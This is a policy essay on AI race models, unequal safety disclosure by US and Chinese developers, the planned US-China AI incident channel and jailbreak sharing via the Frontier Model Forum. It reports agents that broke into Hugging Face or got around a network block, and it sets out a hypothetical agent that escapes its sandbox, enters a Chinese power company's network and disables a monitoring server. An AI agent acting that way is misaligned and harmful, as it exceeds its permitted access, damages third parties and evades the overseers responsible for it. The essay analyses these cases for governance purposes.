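The best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives a reason to worry about some kinds of openness. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its system avoids disaster with probability *s*.

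A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose developer A has a capability of 0.7, developer B has 0.5, enmity is 0.5, and both know these values. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.2, and B can win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning that way is worth almost 0.3 to B, while letting A win is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so B races. If A lowers its safety level to 0.4, its score rises to 0.3, and B would need a safety level below 0.2 to win. Losing to A is also worth 0.2 to B, so B gains nothing by racing. A therefore settles on 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

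With full information, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If A's capability were 0.9, its lead would double to 0.4 and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%. Disaster is therefore more likely when the race is close or when the developers are strongly averse to losing to each other.

Now suppose neither developer knows its own capability or the other's, and μ is 1. If both choose full safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.75. If one cut its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise to about 60%, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.74. Both therefore stay fully safe, and the model predicts no disasters. *Racing to the precipice* concludes more generally, in its abstract, that information increases the risks.

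The average chance of disaster for two developers at an enmity of 0.5 follows a less simple pattern. A higher μ means that skill matters more relative to skipping precautions.

| What each developer knows | Chance of disaster, μ = 1 | Chance of disaster, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% |

Real developers already know roughly how capable their own models are, so disclosure would move them from the middle row to the bottom one. That makes the race safer if μ is 1 and more dangerous if μ is 2. A developer that learns it is far ahead has less need to skimp on safety, but two developers that learn they are nearly level skimp more.

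In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found the same two opposing effects in a more flexible model, where a small lead improves the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. Learning about a rival's capability can therefore raise or lower the danger, depending on how close the rivals are and how much a small lead is worth, neither of which is known for the United States and China.

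The warning also applies less to Chinese developers than it might seem. Anyone can download their open-weight models and measure them, so most of what a rival could learn about their capabilities is already public. The danger would come from revealing how capable unreleased models are, and American companies have at least as many of those.

### Sharing methods, scores and conduct

A safety method is a different kind of information from a capability score, as one change to the model shows. Suppose a new method gives the same safety for half the loss of speed, so that a developer's score becomes *c* − *s*/2. If A and B, with their original capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, both have the method, A can adopt a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%.

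The same calculation also shows why a leader might keep the method to itself. If only A had it, A could choose full safety. B could still win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.3, but winning that way would be worth less than 0.3 to B, while letting A win safely would be worth 0.5 to B. So B would hold back, and the chance of disaster would be zero. But this result depends on the assumption that only the winner's system can do harm. A developer in second or fifth place can also release a model that helps with a cyberattack, or lose control of an agent during a test. For dangers like these, a method that stays inside one company protects people only from that company's models.

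It also helps if rivals can see who is skipping precautions. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two developers share a benefit in each round of a race, and a careless developer gets the larger share because it works faster. If it gets caught, the careful developer takes everything. Suppose the benefit is worth 4, safety costs 1, and carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If nobody ever gets caught, the careful developer earns 0.6 per round and the careless one 2.4. If the careless developer gets caught half the time, the careful one earns 1.8 and the careless one 1.2. (The prize for finishing first, which these figures leave out, could still make carelessness worthwhile.)

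Developers can't always separate the three kinds of information. When Moonshot published a hacking score for Kimi K3.1 Pro, it told the public about a danger and competitors how strong its model was. DeepSeek's account of how its agent got around a network block is easier to share safely, because competitors learn little from it about who is ahead.

### Rules for models that cross borders

Regulators can't enforce a limit without knowing which models exceed it. Nine of twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model calls for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). If two companies each report that their model is below the threshold, one may have used an easier test. This makes it hard to compare American companies with each other, and Chinese companies that publish neither a threshold nor a result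 can't be compared at all.

When model weights are open, unequal disclosure also affects developers and regulators in other countries. About 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now use a Chinese base model, according to the Trivium podcast. For example, a startup in Lyon that adapts one of these base models for a medical product may have to explain the product's risks to European officials without having seen the original developer's tests.

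The European Union has the broadest rules that could apply to Chinese developers. Its AI Act covers foreign companies that offer a model in the EU, and the European Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public download site as offering it. But the duties to test for severe risks and report serious incidents apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

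By a common rule of thumb, the number of training operations is six times the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of training tokens. The largest Qwen 3 model uses 22 billion parameters at a time and trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the threshold. Alibaba would not have had to give the EU a dangerous-capability evaluation of this model, its 2025 flagship, unless the Commission had singled it out. The Act also exempts open models below the threshold from most of its documentation rules. Newer and larger Chinese models may well exceed the threshold.

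Outsiders can estimate the training compute of Alibaba's model only because Alibaba published the model's size and the amount of training data. They can't do this for Claude 4, because Anthropic published neither figure. Anthropic would have to notify the European Commission if Claude 4 exceeded the EU's compute threshold.

Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order models off the market and fine developers. A withdrawal order would have little effect on copies already downloaded. If a Chinese developer explicitly excludes the EU when it releases a model, a company that builds the model into a European product takes on the developer's duties but doesn't get the developer's records. Whether the AI Office has used any of these powers on a Chinese developer is an open question, which a published request, test or fine would settle.

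Even without such a case, this is the most solid argument for caring about the asymmetry, because it doesn't depend on guesses about who would slow down if they knew more. It doesn't require publication, though, because regulators could do much of their work with confidential reports, as long as developers sent them to regulators in other countries.

### What each side says about the other

Politicians can invoke a rival country in an argument without waiting for evidence about it. On 14 September, President Donald Trump dismissed calls for his administration to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, The Korea Times reports. Dossier's commentary *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* makes a related claim about the employees' statement, arguing that nobody could verify Chinese compliance, so an agreement would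 slow only the United States.

Supporters of safety rules also invoke China. Anthropic argues in a paper about 2028 that democracies must stay ahead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the United States extend its lead and also develop technology that would let countries verify each other's promises.

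China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back other countries. China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium podcast.

Better disclosure would weaken some of these claims. If DeepSeek and Alibaba published results from serious tests for loss of control, Americans would find it harder to say that Chinese developers ignore the danger. If the results were bad, or the companies admitted they had never run such tests, Chinese officials would have more trouble presenting AI risk as mainly an American problem.

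Trump's claim would probably hold even if Chinese developers published excellent safety results, because it concerns speed, and a developer that did so could still overtake OpenAI. The better reply to him concerns how much safety rules would reduce the American lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, which gave it a lead of one to two years, and that safety rules would have too small an effect to matter. Later tests of released models found a lead of months, so the lead may be smaller than the article assumed. The argument also applies better to ordinary safety rules than to Amodei's proposal, which is meant to slow progress.

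More disclosure could also make the politics worse by giving each side more of the other's failures to cite. The political argument for openness is the weakest of the four, because nobody can predict which claims a new document would support.

### Reasons to care less

Disclosure doesn't guarantee safety. A company could write an excellent system card for a dangerous model, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI publishes far more about its tests than most developers. But disclosure can expose the same kind of failure at another company, even when it comes too late for one victim. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find three incidents of its own.

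American openness is largely voluntary. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, xAI stopped answering the AI Safety Index survey, and average scores on Stanford's transparency index fell by 17 points in a year. If American companies stopped publishing, the gap with Chinese developers would disappear, but everybody would know less. The sensible goal is therefore more disclosure everywhere, and narrowing the gap is useful only if Chinese developers do it by publishing more. New laws in California, New York and Europe make some American disclosure harder to reverse, but they mostly cover frameworks and incident reports, and officials keep many of the details confidential.

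A harder objection is that governments may make better use of safety information than the public does. Officials can order a company to fix a fault, and a company can tell them things that would be reckless to publish. China's four-hour deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity incidents is stricter than anything in American federal law. For dangers that stay inside one country, confidential reporting to the government may well work better than public disclosure.

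Confidential reporting to governments works much less well across borders. The Cyberspace Administration of China has no obligation to tell Australia or France what a Chinese developer reports to it, and American agencies have no such obligation to China. Schaefer thinks that after a major AI security incident, Beijing would be more likely to withhold information, as it did with COVID-19, than to share what had happened. Confidential reports also don't help with conditional promises like Anthropic's, because the companies that made the promises never see the evidence their competitors report.

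Publishing can also help attackers. Developers have good reason to withhold a working jailbreak or the exact prompts that got a model to explain a dangerous experiment, but less reason to withhold the fact that they tested for biological risk or how often the model refused. Anthropic's policy lists public safety, trade secrets and legal limits such as export controls among the grounds for leaving material out of its risk reports, so readers can't always tell which reason applied.

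Anthropic partly addresses incomplete disclosure by requiring outside review of some reports. If a report on a highly capable model omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must receive a nearly complete version. The reviewer then publishes an opinion on the risks and on whether the omissions were reasonable. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, which is a weakness, and the requirement doesn't cover less capable models. A Chinese developer could adopt the same arrangement without publishing anything useful to an attacker, although a foreign government would probably want a say in choosing the reviewer.

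## The US-China dialogue and incident channel

When a developer reports to its own government in confidence, people in other countries benefit only if that government passes the information on. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up an incident channel through which either government could warn the other of a serious AI incident. By early December neither government seems to have said publicly what counts as an incident, who would receive a warning or when the channel would open.

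### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and no second meeting followed. The Americans wanted to discuss AI's risks, while the Chinese wanted an end to the limits on chip sales, according to Kommersant's *Инструмент не для всех* (2026).

AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic showed how well its Mythos model could hack. On the flight home, Trump said he and Xi Jinping had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When asked which guardrails, he mentioned only "the guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026).

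The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific. He wanted a protocol to stop non-state groups from getting hold of the most powerful models. Such a protocol would be hard to reconcile with publicly releasing model weights, as most leading Chinese developers do.

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. War on the Rocks (2026) quotes him as saying that the world's two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, wrote that the countries had just held their first AI dialogue, which is true only if the Geneva talks are excluded.

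Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue and the channel in Washington later that week. Neither measure would slow AI development. Before the summit, Trump had written that he and China both wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods could be useful even if neither side shared results. For example, a Chinese institute that learned how American testers measure hacking ability could run the same test on a Chinese model without either government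 having to reveal how its country's models had scored.

Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times (2026).

The exchange promised for November may have taken place, depending on what the two governments meant by it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to mean the Shenzhen summit itself, where the presidents did discuss AI. It is unclear whether officials also held a working session on testing. Neither Global Times' report nor The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* mentions such a session or says that the channel had opened.

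### The two governments' accounts

The White House described the September agreement in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's foreign ministry issued its own list of outcomes, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The table compares these accounts, a Chinese summary of the presidents' September meeting, and each side's statements after Shenzhen.

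| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose (September) | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same, and to prevent misuse and abuse of AI together |
| Next exchange (September) | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
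| Human control (September) | Not in the passage on the dialogue and channel | AI must stay under human control |
| AI safety (November) | Trump: "joint guardrails" to come | Closer communication and coordination against safety risks |
| Military use (November) | Bessent: humans must take part in decisions | Xi: AI must always stay under human control, with no mention of military use in Global Times' report |

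The September accounts agree on the main points, though the White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese ministry kept writing "AI". Both governments left out the same practical details. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the American announcement gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

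*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. It is unclear from the announcements how that work relates to the AI channel. If a military AI system caused an accident, officials would need to know which channel to use.

The November accounts are harder to compare because the American one is mostly spoken remarks. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

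Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). In 2024, the two countries had made a much narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

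### Guardrails and the Miami summit

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that the presidents had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". This is weak evidence that they agreed on any guardrails. The phrase doesn't appear in Global Times' report of the Chinese account, and Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed "we're going to do some joint guardrails", which describes a plan. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that the White House gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

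Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. He could support a warning system without contradicting that position, but binding limits on what American companies may build would be hard to reconcile with it.

Trump and Xi's next chance to settle the details is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend (Argumenty i Fakty, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026), and it would be their fourth meeting of the year. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had cut back the G20's agenda and saw the summit as a setting for that meeting. Neither government appears to have announced its AI goals for the summit. The presidents will also have to discuss chips and a trade truce that expires in January.

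### What a working channel needs

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel could work without strategic trust between the two countries. He said it would need designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures, so that officials could clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. To be reliable, the channel would also need a deadline, a standard message, a way to check warnings and facts from companies.

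The definition of an incident matters because an official may have to decide within minutes whether to send a warning. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' preview of the talks, asked whether the definition would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. A definition based on events would be easier to apply than one based on intent, which wouldn't work if nobody knew the intent at first. An event-based definition could cover, for example, any case in which an AI agent enters critical infrastructure abroad without permission, whether or not it does damage.

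Each government also needs an office staffed at all hours. OpenAI's warning to Australia went to a public mailbox and took days to reach the officials who needed it. Bessent and He created the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but a treasury secretary and a vice-premier can't always be on call. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still hadn't specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

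Bessent has spoken of prompt warnings, but "prompt" doesn't set a deadline, so the governments would have to agree on a number of hours and on when the countdown begins. If it begins only when a developer has confirmed that its agent was responsible, a warning could arrive after the other country has drawn its own conclusions. A better rule would require a first message as soon as officials have good reason to suspect an incident, with corrections to follow.

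A standard message format would save time and reduce mistranslation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on something similar for missile tests in 1988. Each had to tell the other the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. For an AI incident, the message could give the affected system, the time of entry, the internet addresses the agent used and whether the agent was still running.

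### An American agent in a Chinese power company

In a hypothetical case, a developer in California is testing an agent on a difficult research question. The agent escapes its sandbox, enters a Guangdong power company's network to look for data, and disables a monitoring server. Nobody is hurt and no customers lose power.

The power company notices the intrusion on Tuesday. As an operator of critical infrastructure, it has to report a serious incident within an hour, so Chinese officials may learn of it the same day. But they don't know who is responsible, because the attack came from rented American servers that a criminal, a spy or an AI agent could have used.

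EconoTimes reports that Bessent described the channel as a way for each side to send warnings about incidents involving its own models. It isn't clear whether Beijing could also use it to ask Washington what is happening. The channel should allow such questions, because the victim may discover an intrusion first, as Hugging Face did in July.

Even if the question gets through, American officials may not be able to answer it, since no federal law specifically requires developers to report such incidents. Officials would have to call the companies one by one, and the responsible developer might not yet know what its agent had done. In July, OpenAI took about nine days to find out what its own agent had done.

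Suppose the developer works it out on Friday and voluntarily tells the Commerce Department. Officials there would have to decide whether a disabled monitoring server is serious enough for a warning, without a published definition to guide them. They would then need to know which American office sends the warning and which Chinese office receives it. Each step could take a day, and no public deadline applies.

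Suppose the United States tells China that an AI agent entered a Chinese network by accident and that the developer has shut it down. Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt this, because an American spy agency that had been caught might say the same thing. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction, but he points out that it's unclear how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack.

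Proving that an incident was an accident would take far too long. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had access to OpenAI's records but still did not publish their report until more than six weeks after the attack began. A Chinese investigator would probably get no such access to an American laboratory.

A warning can still include facts that the victim can check quickly and that a spy would be reluctant to give up. The developer could share the passwords its agent stole and describe the flaw the agent used to get in. The power company could compare these details with its own logs, fix the flaw and see whether the intrusion stopped. A deliberate attacker would lose its access by sending such a warning, although the warning wouldn't prove that the attack was accidental.

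If a developer in Hangzhou is testing the agent and the victim is an American water utility, the warning would break down at different points. Chinese officials might never hear of the intrusion, because the reporting rules don't clearly cover damage to another organization's network. If the agent used an unpublished software flaw, the developer normally couldn't describe it to the utility or the American government. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to share that description, which would be the most convincing part of the warning.

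### What the two governments can find out

Lee and Hedlin think Washington and Beijing should address this shortage of information before working on the line itself. In their view, neither government currently gets the information it would need from its leading AI companies to send useful warnings. They attribute this to a lack of legal duties in the United States and, in China, to a gap between the agencies with power over companies and the people who understand the models.

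They also argue that the American government spends too little on testing. By their figures, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), has an annual budget of $15 million, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. Yet according to the Stanford AI Index report they cite, American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released only one.

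Budgets are a more informative comparison than the number of models, because the British institute also tests American and Chinese models, so its workload doesn't depend on how many British ones exist. CAISI does similar work with about a sixth of the money. The budgets may leave out resources such as free access to models or classified tests elsewhere in the American government, but accounting differences are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

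Lee and Hedlin write that China has no equivalent of CAISSI, a specialised central body with its own mandate. This would complicate the exchange of testing methods that Bessent wants. CAISSI's engineers could meet testers from CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but those testers can't require Chinese developers to adopt the methods they learn.

A duty to report incidents matters more for the channel than a larger testing budget. More money for testing would help governments judge a new model before release, but they wouldn't learn from those tests that an agent had just broken into a power company.

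The Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which reviews the government's role in AI, is developing ways for officials to receive reports of AI-related hacks and other incidents. But the Force isn't a regulator, so its recommendations will bind companies only if somebody with legal authority adopts them. Lee and Hedlin want Congress or the White House to make testing rules mandatory. They also want an industry body or a government agency to choose and pay the companies' auditors, which would stop developers from picking friendly ones.

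For China, they suggest that the Cyberspace Administration set the reporting rules and that technical institutes design and check the tests. They mention a Chinese framework as a possible template. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, are developing it to sort models into three zones. Developers could release green models in full, would release yellow ones in stages or to approved researchers, and would hold back red ones pending a review. The framework could reduce the number of dangerous models in circulation, but a foreign government would not learn from it about an accident during training, because that happens before any decision on release.

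Chinese officials already have some of the authority they would need to require incident reports. According to Lee and Hedlin, the Cyberspace Administration has recently demanded safety tests and protection against loss of control, and officials have visited laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. If Beijing wanted incident reports for the channel, it could probably make them mandatory faster than Congress could.

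### Lessons from the Cold War

War on the Rocks compares the dialogue and channel to Cold War confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps between rivals that reduce secrecy or misunderstanding without limiting what either may build. The AI channel fits this definition because it has no enforcement and does not restrict the models either country develops.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. American presidents used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent misunderstandings. In 1972 the two countries agreed on measures to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. These gave each government a permanent office for routine messages,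 which the US-China AI channel seems to lack.

The centres later began handling cyber incidents too. In October 2016 Barack Obama used the line to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The message got through, but much of the interference had already happened, and a hotline can't make the other government stop.

This history matters mainly because the Americans and Soviets didn't trust each other either, but they cooperated because neither wanted an accidental war. Washington and Beijing have a similar interest in not mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A warning line requires much less, since neither side has to reveal its best models or accept an inspection.

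The comparison is weaker on who has the facts about an incident. The American and Soviet governments owned their missiles and warships and could order their own officers to report. Private companies run most of the agents that might cause an AI incident, and in the United States they can decide whether to notify anyone.

An AI agent's origin is also much harder to trace than a missile's. Each superpower could watch for missile launches with its own satellites and radar, so a false notification risked exposure, but the victim of an intrusion may see only a rented server. Countries also regularly break into each other's computers on purpose, whereas neither navy wanted its ships to collide. A claim that one intrusion was accidental is therefore harder to believe, and the government that receives it might not want to admit which other intrusions it has noticed.

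Confidence-building measures can also collapse when relations worsen. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks points out that even such a break can be useful, because a rival that stops following an agreed routine gives early warning that something has changed. The AI channel doesn't yet have such a routine, so it can't provide this warning.

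The line also needs regular use. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The phones presumably worked, but nobody in Beijing would talk. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. They could start with test messages and reports of minor incidents, which would show whether officials answer and how quickly.

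### Whether the talks are worth having

Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, wrote before the May summit that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" and mainly wants better access to American chips. After the summit, he said that China had shown little interest in discussing shared risks during the earlier talks. Kommersant's account of the Geneva meeting supports his view of what the Chinese side wanted in 2024.

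Events since then only partly support him. China accepted the channel in September without winning a general end to the chip controls, and Xi still called for closer coordination on AI risks three days after the new restrictions of 16 November. So Beijing hasn't made talks conditional on chips, at least in public. But agreeing to a channel with no published rules commits a government to very little. Either country would give better evidence of good faith by naming an office or sending a warning that embarrassed one of its own companies.

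Some former American officials support the talks even if they produce no agreement. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, said they show the United States where China is going with AI and what its "successes and failures" are (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a sensible reason to attend, because an American tester might learn a lot from which dangers a Chinese counterpart asks about, even if that counterpart reveals no results.

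Chu also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials can read these remarks, and will be less candid if they think the Americans are looking for weaknesses. The Chinese officials will also be trying to learn about American laboratories. Discussing testing methods would give both sides some insight with less risk than discussing particular models, whose weaknesses an opponent could exploit.

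Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the channel would be easy to set up but questions whether the governments will use it effectively. He told Lim and Kok that the plan did not include private companies. Company engineers will usually have the first evidence of an incident, and if a warning has to pass through two governments, the engineers who could act on it may be the last to receive it.

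## Exchange between developers, scientists and testers

Companies, researchers and testing institutes can also exchange safety information without waiting for governments to pass it on. Several such exchanges exist among Western organisations or among scientists, but few include a Chinese developer. How much these exchanges could achieve depends partly on what developers can share without helping rivals build stronger models.

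### What rivals can share safely

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) rates four areas by what a country might lose if it cooperated with a rival. The areas are protocols (written procedures and standards), verification (methods for confirming claims about, for example, how much computing power a training run used), evaluations (tests of models) and infrastructure (the shared software and computers that safety researchers use).

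| Area | Advances AI generally | Gives the rival an advantage | Reveals other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

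These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but they explain why testing, which governments most often propose to discuss, is one of the harder subjects.

Testers use elicitation techniques to draw out a model's best performance, and the same techniques can improve a product. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some of their models. A test for biological weapons has a further problem, because its questions may contain knowledge that a government wants to keep secret.

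This reasoning gives a rough ranking of safety information by how risky it is to share. An agreed definition of an AI incident reveals almost nothing. A refusal rate or advice on building a sandbox reveals a little. Hacking tests are riskier, particularly if they include the elicitation techniques, and the questions from a biological weapons test are the riskiest.

A country may even benefit from sharing a safety method. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and American officials could explain the early locks without revealing how the weapons worked.

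### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta had joined by June 2025, according to the Forum's *Membership* page, so all six members were American.

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share three types of information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons. For example, if Google's testers found a jailbreak that also worked on Claude, they could send Anthropic the exact wording in confidence, and Anthropic could fix the problem before attackers found it.

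The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that its members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety procedures. They have also used the exchange to write guidance on requests that could serve either research or an attack. The update gives no numbers and describes no particular flaw. No outsider appears to check the exchange, though a member can easily check a jailbreak by trying it on its own model.

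None of the three categories clearly covers a developer's own agent breaking into someone else's system. A warning about the agent that OpenAI staff saw using the internet in May 2026 could have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests before July. Both companies belong to the Forum, but neither has said that the Forum carried such a warning.

### Whether a Chinese company could join

The Frontier Model Forum's written membership criteria don't mention nationality. A member must be able to develop or deploy frontier models, which the Forum's *Our mission* page defines as models that outperform all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Most estimates put the leading Chinese models four to eight months behind the American ones, so several would probably qualify.

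The safety criteria are a bigger obstacle. A member must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing severe risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay a release. It must also support third-party evaluations and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. Z.ai could cite its two-week delay in releasing the GLM-5.3 weights. But Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba had no published safety framework in July 2026, so they would probably fail on documentation alone.

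Forum members' relations with Chinese companies may matter more than the membership criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the Forum to share information about suspected distillation by Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it took part. If DeepSeek joined, it would receive reports about its own alleged conduct unless the other members shared them elsewhere.

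A narrower exchange, limited to jailbreaks, is more plausible. The Forum plans to try sharing information with companies that aren't members, starting with other frontier developers, which it hasn't named. xAI and Mistral would be easier first partners than a Chinese company, but a jailbreak exchange could work with DeepSeek too. Neither side would have to reveal how it trained its model, and each could test the jailbreaks it received.

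### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and companies that regularly exchange information can attract suspicion. They can share a jailbreak with fairly little legal risk, but it is legally dangerous for them to share prices or release dates, or to agree to hold back a new model. Since 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have told companies that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats are unlikely to cause antitrust problems. That guidance wasn't written for AI models, and people familiar with the Forum's work on distillation told reporters that uncertainty about antitrust was limiting what members shared.

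*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported a similar effort in September. AI companies made a broader request for an exemption that would let them slow development together. Trump administration officials called it "moat-digging", an attempt to shut out competitors, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

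Developers don't need an exemption that broad to exchange jailbreaks. Congress could protect a short list of subjects, such as jailbreaks, stolen weights and escaped agents, and leave agreements about the pace of development under the ordinary rules. To help Western and Chinese developers share safety information, the law would also have to protect exchanges with foreign companies.

### Scientists and journals

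American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. From 2017 through 2022, the last year their figures cover, China was also the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers, though most of those papers had no foreign author.

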